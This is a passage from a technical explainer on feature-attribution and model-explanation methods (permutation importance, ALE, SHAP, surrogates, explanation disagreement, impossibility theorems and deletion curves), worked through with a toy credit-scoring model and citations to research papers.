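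The errors can be very large. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to a dataset of 506 Boston neighbourhoods. The model explained about 92% of the variation in house values in the test data. Shuffling ranked residential zoning as the most important feature, with a score of about 220. The variance of the house values was about 84, so predictions made after shuffling zoning were far worse than guessing the average every time. SHAP also attributed 448 to the property tax rate for a house with a predicted value of 6.0, because its calculation included predictions as low as −1,000.

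Borgonovo and colleagues found little distortion for a random forest on the same data. This fits with Hooker and Mentch's results. A forest may assign importance to the wrong one of two correlated features, but it can only return averages of outcomes in its training data, so it cannot predict a house value of −1,000. A regression with interaction terms has no such limit. An analyst can check for out-of-range predictions by plotting the model's predictions on the shuffled rows beside its ordinary predictions, as Borgonovo and colleagues did.

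### Conditional permutation and retraining

Conditional permutation keeps the rows realistic by shuffling a feature only among people with similar values for the other features. In the lender's data, people with the same late-fee value also have the same missed-payment value, so the shuffle changes nothing and the missed payment gets an importance of 0. Card use still gets 725 because it is independent of the other two.

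With more features, few people match exactly, so the analyst has to model how each feature depends on the rest. Borgonovo and colleagues first transform every feature so that its values follow a bell curve. They then predict the feature being scored from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and convert the results back to the original scale. This reduced zoning's score from about 220 to 0.72 and put access to highways and the tax rate at the top of the ranking. But their second method, which generates artificial stand-ins for each feature, left zoning at 54. Both methods are proven to work when the features follow a certain kind of joint distribution, so the gap between 0.72 and 54 suggests that the housing data do not follow it closely.

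To calculate drop-and-retrain importance, also called LOCO ("leave one covariate out"), researchers remove a column, train a new model without it and measure how much the error rises. Without the missed payment, a new credit model can use the late fee to reproduce every score, so the importance is again 0. Without card use, the best prediction is 20 for people with a clean record and 45 for everyone else, which gives an error of 362.5. This is half of the 725 from shuffling, because the retrained model predicts an average, while shuffling makes the original model use wrong values.

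Both methods measure what a feature adds to the others, so they can make a whole group of features look useless. The missed payment and the late fee each get 0, but removing both raises the error by 212.5. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing correlated features in pairs as well as singly, because single-feature scores cannot show the effect of removing two together. In experiments from *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020), dropping one feature at a time failed on a gene dataset and on images of handwritten digits, where many features carry overlapping information.

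That paper's method, SAGE, applies Shapley's rule to the reduction in the model's error instead of to the model's score. With the marginal removal rule, card use gets 334.4 and the missed payment gets 184.4. Unlike the results of shuffling, these values add up to the variance, 518.75. With the conditional rule, the late fee and the missed payment get 87.5 each.

Retraining also means that the analyst is testing what another model could do with the remaining data, not the lender's model. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) finds that the accuracy of the result depends on how well the retrained models fit, so a badly trained one makes the missing feature look more important than it is. Training a new model for each of hundreds of features takes a lot of computation too.

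The results can differ a lot. Hooker and Mentch used a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high with ordinary shuffling but low when they retrained the forest on the shuffled column, presumably because features such as the season carry much of the same information. Someone choosing features by ordinary shuffling might have kept temperature and discarded the year, which was more useful.

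### Partial dependence and individual curves

A ranking doesn't show whether more of a feature raises or lowers the score. Partial dependence plots, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, show this as a curve. The analyst sets one feature to the same value for everyone, leaves the other features unchanged, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for a range of values gives the curve. Plotting each person's predictions separately instead of averaging them gives individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves.

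ICEᵢ(v) = f(person i's features, with feature j set to v)

PD(v) = average of ICEᵢ(v) over all people

For card use in the credit model, the partial dependence curve rises from 15 to 50. The ICE curves come in two kinds:

| Applicants | Score with low card use | Score with high card use | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean payment record | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Missed payment | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| Average (partial dependence) | 15 | 50 | 35 |

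No applicant's score rises by 35 points. High card use never leads to a refusal for half of the applicants, although the average crosses the lender's limit of 40 and so suggests that it does.

The average can also hide an effect completely. Suppose a different lender's model gives every applicant for a short loan a score of 40. For a long loan, it gives tenants 60 and homeowners 20. If half of the applicants own their homes, the partial dependence curve for the length of the loan is flat at 40. A reader would conclude that the length doesn't matter, although changing it moves every applicant's score by 20 points. The ICE curves show the two groups, and permutation importance against the model's own scores is 200. Provided that tenants and homeowners both apply for loans of both lengths, no off-data inputs are involved and the averaging alone causes the error.

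ICE curves are therefore worth plotting alongside any partial dependence plot, and they need no extra runs of the model. With thousands of applicants the lines overlap, so the analyst has to show only a sample or guess which second feature to colour the lines by.

Both kinds of curve have the same weakness as shuffling when features are correlated. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) trained a decision tree on 200 cases in which two features were nearly equal. The true outcome was x₁ + x₂². The partial dependence curve for x₁ was much too high at low values of x₁ because it included predictions for cases with a low x₁ and a high x₂. The training data contained no such cases, and the tree greatly overestimated their outcomes.

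Averaging the predictions only for people who really have each value avoids this problem, but Apley shows that the resulting curve, which he calls a marginal plot, mixes in the effects of every correlated feature. In the lender's data, the marginal plot for the late fee rises from 20 to 45, although the formula doesn't use the fee.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), keeps to realistic cases without mixing the features' effects. It works in four steps:

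1. Divide the feature's range into intervals that contain equal numbers of people.
2. For each person in an interval, run the model twice, once with the feature at the lower edge of the interval and once at the upper edge, leaving everything else unchanged.
3. Average the differences between the two predictions within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from left to right, and shift the curve so that its average is zero.

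ALE(v) = sum over intervals k up to v of { average over people i in interval k of [ f(upper edge of k, rest of i) − f(lower edge of k, rest of i) ] } − constant

ALE changes each person's feature value only slightly, so the altered cases stay close to real ones. Subtracting one prediction from the other for the same person cancels out whatever that person's other features add to both. In Apley's example, the x₂² term is the same in both predictions and cancels out, which leaves the correct straight line for x₁. Apley also trained a neural network on each of 50 fresh samples of similar data. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

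ALE also takes less computation than partial dependence. It needs two predictions per person, regardless of the number of intervals, while partial dependence needs one per person for each point on the curve. With 50 points, partial dependence needs 25 times as many predictions.

The protection depends on small steps. A yes-or-no feature has only one step, from 0 to 1, so ALE for the missed-payment feature in the credit model still creates examples of people with a missed payment and no late fee. Features that are almost exact copies of each other cause problems at any step size.

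ALE also lacks an advantage of partial dependence, where every point on the curve describes the same group of people. Suppose card use and missed payments were continuous measures spread evenly between 0 and 1, and nearly equal for each applicant. The slope for card use is 20 + 30B. Applicants with the lowest card use have B near 0, so the ALE curve starts with a slope of about 20. Those with the highest have B near 1, so it ends with a slope of about 50. The curve bends upwards because it joins slopes from different people, even though each applicant's ICE curve is a straight line. A lender could easily misread the bend as evidence that card use becomes more harmful as it increases, and conclude that only heavy users need to cut back.

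Neither curve is reliable when interactions are strong. If a model multiplies two correlated features that average zero, partial dependence is flat and ALE is U-shaped. Apley says it is unclear which is more meaningful, or whether a separate curve for each feature means much here. Plotting the pair together, which both methods allow, solves this, but the number of pairs soon becomes too large to inspect as features are added.

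### Averaged SHAP values

Many analysts make a global ranking by computing SHAP values for every case, dropping the minus signs and taking the average for each feature:

global score of feature j = average of |φⱼ(xᵢ)| over all people i

They drop the signs because the positive and negative values would otherwise cancel. With the marginal rule, the SHAP values for the four kinds of applicant are:

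| Card use (A) | Missed payment (B) | Score | SHAP value for A | SHAP value for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | −13.75 | −8.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 13.75 | −16.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | −21.25 | 8.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 70 | 21.25 | 16.25 |
| Average without signs | | | 17.5 | 12.5 |

The late fee gets 0. With the conditional rule, it would share the missed payment's 12.5 equally, at 6.25 each.

The averages no longer show that card use raises the score, since a feature that lowered it just as much would get the same 17.5. They also don't show the interaction, since the model 10 + 35A + 25B, which has no interaction, gives the same averages. Plotting each person's SHAP value for a feature against their value of that feature would distinguish the two models. For card use, the original model gives two different SHAP values at each end of the feature's range, while the other model gives only one.

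Averaging also hides effects that are large but rare. Suppose a model adds 50 points for a past bankruptcy, which 1% of applicants have, and 4 points for living in a city, which half of them do, and that the two are independent. The average absolute SHAP value is 0.99 for bankruptcy and 2 for city residence. Permutation importance with squared error reverses the order, giving 49.5 for bankruptcy and 8 for city residence, because squaring gives large changes more weight. Both rankings are valid, but an analyst who kept only the top features by average absolute SHAP value could drop bankruptcy, even though it decides the outcome for the applicants who have one.

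Even a score of exactly zero doesn't show that a model ignores a feature. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a two-feature example in which all the real cases lie on a ring. The model's output on the ring depends on feature 1, but the feature's SHAP value is zero for every real case. This happens because the marginal rule also uses inputs off the ring, and the model's outputs there are chosen to cancel feature 1's effect exactly. Such a cancellation is unlikely to happen by chance, but a developer could arrange it to hide the model's use of a feature.

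As a remedy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling every column of the table separately, which breaks all the links between features, and computing the SHAP values for these artificial rows. They prove that if a feature's average is then small, removing the feature has little effect on the model, even if the values come from KernelSHAP and are only approximate. A large average, however, doesn't prove that the feature matters. In the credit model with the extra term 40(B − C), the late fee would have a large average on the shuffled table, although it makes no difference to any real applicant.

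### How much of the model the summaries keep

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared these methods by trying to rebuild a model from its explanation. They read the effect of each feature value off a curve, added up the effects and checked how closely the total matched the model's prediction for new cases. They prove that when features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best summary of the model that treats each feature separately.

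For the credit model, this sum is 2.5 + 35A + 25B, the same formula as LIME's equal-weight surrogate. It does not account for 11% of the variation in the scores. That 11% comes from the interaction, so no set of one-feature curves could recover it.

Real data are less tidy. Selbæk and Hammer tested four types of model on 13 datasets and measured the share of variation that each method reproduced:

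| Source of the curves | Share of variation reproduced |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 |
| ALE | 0.713 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 |
| LIME | 0.540 |

SHAP's lead over ALE and partial dependence was statistically significant. On artificial data with independent features, the lead disappeared and SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence, as the proof implies. LIME scored low partly because the effects it estimated were too small. Rescaling each curve to fit the model raised its score to 0.762.

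This result supports SHAP curves, not the usual bar chart of averages. Selbæk and Hammer averaged the SHAP values of people with similar values of a feature and kept the signs, so their curves had a direction and a shape. They also excluded a credit dataset because most of its columns were yes-or-no features, for which every curve is two points. The comparison may therefore be a poor guide for lenders whose data are mostly yes-or-no features.

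The near tie between ALE and partial dependence is more surprising. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) gives the standard advice that ALE is the robust choice for correlated inputs. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that real data contain both correlations, which favour ALE, and interactions, which make its curves hard to add together, but they did not test this explanation. An analyst with correlated features can reasonably plot both. If the two curves differ, the cause is probably an interaction or the model's behaviour away from the data, and the ICE curves may show which.

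### Global surrogates

A global surrogate is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, that an analyst trains to predict the complex model's outputs instead of the real outcomes. Unlike a set of curves, a tree can represent interactions. A tree that splits on card use and then on the missed payment reproduces the credit model exactly. For a model with hundreds of features, a tree small enough to read will get some of the model's outputs wrong, so the analyst has to report how well it fits.

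Fit, or fidelity, can mean the share of decisions on which the two models agree. It can also mean the share of variation in the scores that the surrogate reproduces:

R² = 1 − (sum of (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))²) / (sum of (f(xᵢ) − average score)²)

Here f is the complex model and g is the surrogate. The analyst should calculate either measure on cases that were not used to train the surrogate. The two measures can give very different impressions. In the experiment on crescents of points, Burger found that the surrogates' average squared error near the explained cases was almost twice as large against the network's yes-or-no decisions as against its probabilities.

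A surrogate can fit a model well on average and still fail completely for a small group. Suppose that in another lender's data 60% of applicants have no problems, 28% have only high card use, 10% have only a missed payment and 2% have both. An analyst explains the credit model with the surrogate 10 + 20A + 10B. It matches the model's score exactly for the first three groups and reproduces 86% of the variation overall. But it gives applicants with both problems a score of 40 instead of 70. Because 40 is just within the limit, the surrogate approves every applicant the lender refuses, even though it agrees with 98% of the lender's decisions.

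Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for gaps of this kind between groups defined by sex or race. They used data on income, law students, hospital patients and reoffending, and trained two kinds of surrogate: small decision trees and additive models, which sum one curve per feature. For each they calculated

fidelity gap = average fit over everyone − fit for the worst-served group

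The largest gap was for a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam. For the worst-served of five racial groups, the additive surrogate agreed with the network 13.5 percentage points less often than it did on average. In the other three datasets, the gap was never more than 1.5 points. The worst-served group was not always the smallest, so a validator can't identify it from group sizes.

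The gap between groups also depends on how fit is measured. For one model of hospital deaths, Balagopalan and colleagues found that a tree's agreement with the model's decisions differed by only 1.2 points between men and women. The difference was 8.1 points when they measured how well the tree's scores separated the patients the model expected to die from the rest. Deaths were rare, so the tree could match most decisions by predicting survival. Training the trees on equal numbers from each group did not reliably close the gaps, and in one case substantially widened them.

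A surrogate's fit should therefore come with a breakdown by group and by decision, with refusals separate from acceptances. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) also recommends reporting the share of cases in which the fit is acceptable and marking the regions where it isn't. A breakdown only helps if someone thinks of the right groups. In the example above, the problem would show up in a breakdown by decision but might not in one by sex or age.

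If a surrogate fits well everywhere, the lender could use it instead of the complex model. On the classification datasets in Selbæk and Hammer's study, the complex models scored 0.917 on an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing, and additive models trained directly on the outcomes scored 0.900. In guidance summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests that insurers consider simpler models where the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations. Whether a difference of 0.017 justifies the work of explaining a complex model depends on how serious the errors are.

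### Which question each method answers

Ewald and colleagues show that no importance score can reveal both whether a feature is informative by itself and whether it adds anything to the other features. The same credit model and the same data therefore give different answers to different questions:

| Question | Method | Card use | Missed payment | Late fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much do the model's scores change if this input is scrambled? | Permutation importance | 725 | 425 | 0 |
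| How much do they change if the input stays consistent with the others? | Conditional permutation | 725 | 0 | 0 |
| How much accuracy would a new model lose without this feature? | Drop-and-retrain | 362.5 | 0 | 0 |
| How does the average score change if everyone's value changes? | Partial dependence | +35 | +25 | 0 |
| How far does this feature typically move a score from the average? | Averaged SHAP, marginal rule | 17.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
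| How do the scores of people with and without this feature differ? | Marginal plot | +35 | +25 | +25 |

A validator can use the first row to see whether the model uses the late fee, after checking that the model behaves sensibly on the shuffled data. A lender deciding whether to stop paying for data on missed payments needs the third row, which shows that a new model would be just as accurate without that data. But the new model would rely on the late fee instead, so the reasons for its refusals would change.

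## Why explanations disagree, and what attributions cannot show

LIME, SHAP and gradient methods often give conflicting reasons for the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) examines how often this happens and what people do about it.

They first interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One described two explanations of a loan refusal, in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one and against it in the other. Nearly all of them thought that raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures:

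| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that appear in both lists |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same sign |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of two whole rankings, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) |
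| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order |

They then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient for each feature by that feature's value, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The data covered news articles, photographs, 4,937 criminal defendants described by 7 features, and 1,000 German loan applicants described by 20. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement, because they increased the number of samples until the results barely changed and calculated the defendants' Shapley values exactly.

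For a neural network trained on the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation in several cases. The methods generally disagreed more about the German loans. For news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same word the same rank for less than a tenth of the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large regions of the image, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

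In a separate study, 25 people from universities and firms each compared five pairs of explanations of the network's predictions about defendants. When they saw a conflict, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient × input in only 7.0%. Their reasons included a method's theory or publication date (33%), a closer match with their intuition (32%) and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). None of these reasons shows that an explanation is faithful, and choosing by intuition favours whichever explanation is more plausible.

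The paper's best-known figure, that 86% of practitioners resolve disagreements between explanations arbitrarily or don't know how to resolve them, is based on only 14 people who said they encountered such disagreements at work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two suggested measuring faithfulness, although faithfulness metrics can disagree too.

### Different questions about one model

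Some conflicts arise because two methods measure different things. The person with low card use, a missed payment and a late fee scores 20 in the credit model. If features can again take any value between 0 and 1, the slope is 50 for card use and 10 for the missed payment, so the gradient ranks card use first. Gradient × input gives the missed payment 10 and card use 0, because this person's card use is 0. Integrated Gradients with the all-zero reference gives the same result.

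Both rankings are correct. The gradient shows that a small rise in card use would hurt this person most. The other two methods divide the 10-point gap between this person and someone with no problems. Card use cannot account for any of that gap because it is zero for both people.

Krishna and colleagues found the same split in the data on defendants. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs consistently disagreed with each other.

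Sarpong and Commey trace many conflicts to five choices: how a method treats absent features, which reference it uses, what path it follows from the reference to the input, how it samples altered cases, and what rule it uses to pass credit back through a network's layers. They argue that asking which of two methods is correct usually makes no sense until someone has stated these choices. Stating them is a good first step for an analyst with two conflicting lists. But not every conflict should be treated as a difference in purpose, since one list may be wrong because of sampling noise or arbitrary scores for off-data inputs.

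Recording a feature differently can also change an explanation. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, sorted age into bands while keeping the classifier fixed, and compared the change in each explanation with the method's ordinary variation between runs. KernelSHAP's attribution for age changed by more than this variation in all six settings, and LIME's in only two. LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs, which could have hidden a real change, so this difference doesn't show that LIME is more reliable. Depending on the setting, 45% to 94% of cases had a large change in SHAP values but no change in the predicted class.

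### Near-equal models

Explanations can also differ because the models differ, even if their predictions match. The second credit model from the SHAP section, 10 + 20A + 10C + 30AC, is a twin of the original, because it gives every real applicant the same score but uses the late fee instead of the missed payment. No test of accuracy on the lender's records can separate them, and a training run could produce either. For the refused applicant, the SHAP values are:

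| Model | Removal rule | Card use (A) | Missed payment (B) | Late fee (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | All-zero reference | 35 | 25 | 0 |
| Twin | All-zero reference | 35 | 0 | 25 |
| Original | Conditional | 22.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Twin | Conditional | 22.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

With the all-zero reference, the two explanations share only one of their top two features and have a rank correlation of 0.5, though neither is wrong. The conditional rule cannot show which feature a model uses, but an analyst can find out by running the model on someone with high card use, a missed payment and no late fee. The original model outputs 70 and the twin outputs 30.

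Near-equal models are common in practice. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then compared their SHAP rankings for cases where all five predicted the same class. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

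Across 20 of the datasets, 76.8% of pairs differed on at least one of the three most important features. For 200 people in US census data, the top features in explanations of a boosted-tree model's income predictions were mostly marital status, relationship and occupation, while those for the logistic regression were education, sex and age. An auditor who read only the top three features might suspect sex discrimination in the logistic regression but not in the boosted-tree model.

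Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model causes the disagreement, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the disagreement itself. The models agreed on the predicted class but not the score, so they were less alike than the twins. The study also used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, so some of the disagreement may come from the explanation method. In its main controlled test, boosted-tree models trained with different random seeds had a rank correlation of 1. But XGBoost, the software used, does no random sampling by default, so changing the seed normally produces the same model.

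Neural networks are a clearer case of disagreement within one type. In Thackshanaramana's comparison of three types of model, the average correlation was 0.552 between two neural networks, not much higher than the 0.509 between a neural network and a tree-based model. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that image classifiers with nearly equal accuracy that differed only in their random starting weights often had markedly different attributions for the same predicted class. Requiring the networks to be closer in accuracy made little difference to how well their explanations agreed.

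### One attribution, opposite behaviour

The twins show that models with the same predictions can have different attributions. The reverse problem is more serious for a reader who has only the attributions, because models that behave in opposite ways can share them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can happen for any method and set of models that meet these conditions:

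- The attributions are complete, meaning that they add up to the prediction minus the average prediction for the reference data.
- The attributions are linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the explained case with freely chosen straight segments further away, and the reference data include values outside the nearby region.

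SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet the first two conditions, and ordinary neural networks of moderate size can meet the third.

A one-feature example shows how the proof works. Suppose that a lender's score depends only on card use, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the reference data. An applicant with card use of 0.5 scores 50. Here are three possible models, each made of straight segments and each giving a score of 0 at both ends of the range:

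| Shape of the model | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.6 | Average score | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of 60 at 0.6 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Peak of 60 at 0.4 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Flat at 50 from 0.4 to 0.6 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Each model uses only one feature, so completeness fixes that feature's attribution at 50 − 30 = 20 in all three. If the lender refuses anyone who scores above 40, reducing card use to 0.4 would get the applicant a loan under the first model, raise the score under the second and change nothing under the third. Integrated Gradients with a reference of 0 cannot distinguish the models either, because it gives card use an attribution of 50 in each.

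The general construction is the same. Bilodeau and colleagues start with any behaviour near the applicant and any target attribution, then raise or lower the model's output elsewhere until the average over the reference data gives that attribution. Linearity ensures that the other features, which the model ignores, do not affect the result.

Now suppose that someone has to decide from the attribution alone whether the score rises or falls with card use. Whatever rule they follow, they see 20 for both of the first two models. If the rule answers "rises" with probability h, it is right about the first model with probability h and about the second with probability 1 − h. In the language of statistical tests, the theorem states that

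specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among models with one behaviour, and sensitivity is the lowest such probability among models with the other. Answering by coin flip is enough to make the two add up to 1.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem limits what a reader can infer from the attributions. Sarpong and Commey misread it as showing that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

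The theorem is also a worst-case result. It doesn't show that attributions are uninformative about every model, or that a reader with other information can do no better than guess. It doesn't cover the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects whether a sufficiently small change in a feature affects the score.

They tested whether the result matters in practice, using ordinarily trained neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approvals, and three image datasets. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the model's output more than lowering it would, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on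 the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

The test of direction may somewhat understate how well SHAP shows direction, because it used only each attribution's sign and size. In a linear model where a feature raises the score, people with a below-average value of that feature get a negative SHAP value for it. A reader who also knew whether the person was above or below average could therefore have done better on the test. Still, many people read a positive SHAP value as advice to lower the feature.

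*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other cases that the prediction alone had left possible. By this definition, SHAP with the marginal rule is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth but informative about shallow ones. Gradients become informative if the reader knows that the model has no steep slopes or sharp bends, and counterfactuals become informative if the reader knows that the model's score cannot change too fast. Without such limits on the model, even a finite collection of explanations is uninformative.

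In the credit model, the refused applicant's values of 35, 25 and 0, computed against the all-zero reference, fit both the original model and 10 + 35A + 25B. A reader who knew that the lender's model had no interactions could rule out the original and work out every other applicant's score. A lender could therefore make its explanations more useful by stating how complex its model is allowed to be.

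Bilodeau and colleagues' own remedy is to decide on a precise question and answer it by running the model. A single run with card use at 0.4 separates the three models in the table. To check whether a feature has any effect within a range, a program can try n random values from that range and report an effect only if it sees one. It never raises a false alarm, and its chance of missing a real effect is at most

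(1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the width of the range, ε is the smallest change in the score that matters and L is the steepest slope the model can have. The limit on steepness is essential, because without it the model could have a narrow spike between the tested values. The cost also grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in output with over 90% probability, if the features vary by 5% and the slope is at most 1. That is cheap for a small credit model but could be expensive for a large neural network.

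### Rankings of correlated features

Direct queries can show what one model does, but a bank may also want a ranking of features that stays the same when it retrains. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can have all three of these properties when retraining can reverse their order:

- Faithful: one feature ranks above another whenever the model's attribution for it is larger.
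- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training could produce.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair, with no ties. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to a total.

The original model and its twin are enough for the proof. With the marginal rule, the missed payment has an average absolute SHAP value of 12.5 in the original and 0 in the twin, and the late fee has 0 and 12.5. The remaining feature has 17.5 in both. A complete ranking must put either the missed payment or the late fee above the other, and a stable ranking must use the same order for both models. Ranking the missed payment higher is unfaithful to the twin, and ranking the late fee higher is unfaithful to the original. The same argument works for any two features that different training runs can rank in opposite orders.

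Correlation between features makes such reversals in feature rankings likely. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a model gives an equally accurate model. A training method that favours neither feature will produce both versions equally often, so either feature is equally likely to rank higher. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

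They also estimate how lopsided the importance scores become in gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct the remaining errors. Suppose the first tree splits on one of two features with correlation ρ. It also captures the part of the signal that the features share, which leaves the other feature with a fraction 1 − ρ² of its variance. If later splits are proportional to the remaining signal, and importance is proportional to the number of splits, then

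importance of the feature chosen first / importance of the other = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

The formula greatly exaggerates the imbalance when features are strongly correlated, as their simulations with XGBoost show:

| Ratio of splits | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Trees with a single split | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Trees of depth 3 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
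| Trees of depth 6 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |

One reason is that a single split captures only part of a feature's signal. The impossibility proof doesn't depend on the formula, though. Even a ratio of 1.3 reverses a ranking when the other feature happens to come first. Random forests train their trees independently, so the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. Lasso, a linear method that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest, can make the ratio infinite.

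Correlated features can keep a stable order if their effects differ clearly, but it is uncertain how large the difference must be. Two of Caraker and colleagues' experiments used a correlation of 0.9 and the same difference in true effects, but the order reversed in 48% of comparisons in one and in none in the other. In a simulated credit model, 20% of the main reasons for refusal changed between retrained models at a correlation of 0.3, none changed at 0.5 to 0.7, and 28% changed at 0.9. Correlation alone is therefore a poor guide to which rankings will change.

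### Ties, groups and single models

A lender has to give up one of the three properties, and the best choice depends on what the explanation is for. Stability is the easiest to give up when explaining a refusal, because the applicant needs to know about the model that made the decision. An applicant refused by the original credit model should hear about the missed payment, and one refused by the twin should hear about the late fee, and both reasons would be true. Caraker and colleagues worry that a refused applicant's official reasons could depend on a random seed. But the lender chose arbitrarily between two equally accurate models, and a more stable explanation would only hide that choice.

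Someone studying what the data can support should instead accept ties between features. Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models, averaging their attributions and reporting features as tied when their order is unclear. In simulations, averaging 25 models reduced reversals within groups of correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%. An alternative method, which leaves features unranked when their confidence intervals overlap, had even fewer reversals (0.2–3.1%) but ranked only about 22 of 40 pairs.

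An average of attributions can be wrong for every model included in it. Averaging the twin models' values for the all-zero reference gives 35 for card use and 12.5 each for the missed payment and the late fee, although neither model uses both. Caraker and colleagues suggest that a lender with this problem could name the tied features jointly as the main reasons for a refusal. With the twin models, the lender would then tell the applicant that the late fee mattered even if the lender's model did not use it.

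Grouping the correlated features avoids this. If SHAP treats the missed payment and the late fee as one feature, payment history, the values are 35 for card use and 25 for payment history under both models. This explanation is faithful and stable, but the applicant can't learn from it whether to dispute the fee. The lender can answer that by running its own model with the fee removed.

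## Testing faithfulness by changing the inputs

Running the model with the late fee removed also tests any explanation that mentions the fee. If an explanation is right about which features produced a score, altering those features should change the score as the explanation implies, and altering the others should change it little. Researchers have built many metrics on this idea, but the same explanation can do well on one and badly on another, mostly because the metrics alter different features or alter them in different ways.

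### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two curves for testing heat maps of photographs. Until then, researchers had often checked whether a map covered the box that a person had drawn around the object. But a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road under it, and a map that correctly showed this would lose marks. Deletion avoids the human judgement:

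1. Rank the features from most to least important, according to the explanation.
2. Record the model's score for the original case.
3. Remove the top feature and record the score again, then the next, until none is left.
4. Plot the scores against the share of features removed and measure the area under the curve.

A good ranking makes the score fall early, so a small area is better. Insertion instead starts with everything removed and restores the features in order of importance, so a large area is better.

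Here are both curves for the refused applicant, with 0 as the removed value:

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Scores during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card use, missed payment, late fee | 70, 20, 10, 10 | 23.3 | 10, 30, 70, 70 | 46.7 |
| Missed payment, card use, late fee | 70, 30, 10, 10 | 26.7 | 10, 20, 70, 70 | 43.3 |
| Card use, late fee, missed payment | 70, 20, 20, 10 | 26.7 | 10, 30, 30, 70 | 33.3 |
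| Late fee, missed payment, card use | 70, 70, 30, 10 | 46.7 | 10, 10, 20, 70 | 23.3 |
| Average of all six possible rankings | | 33.3 | | 33.3 |

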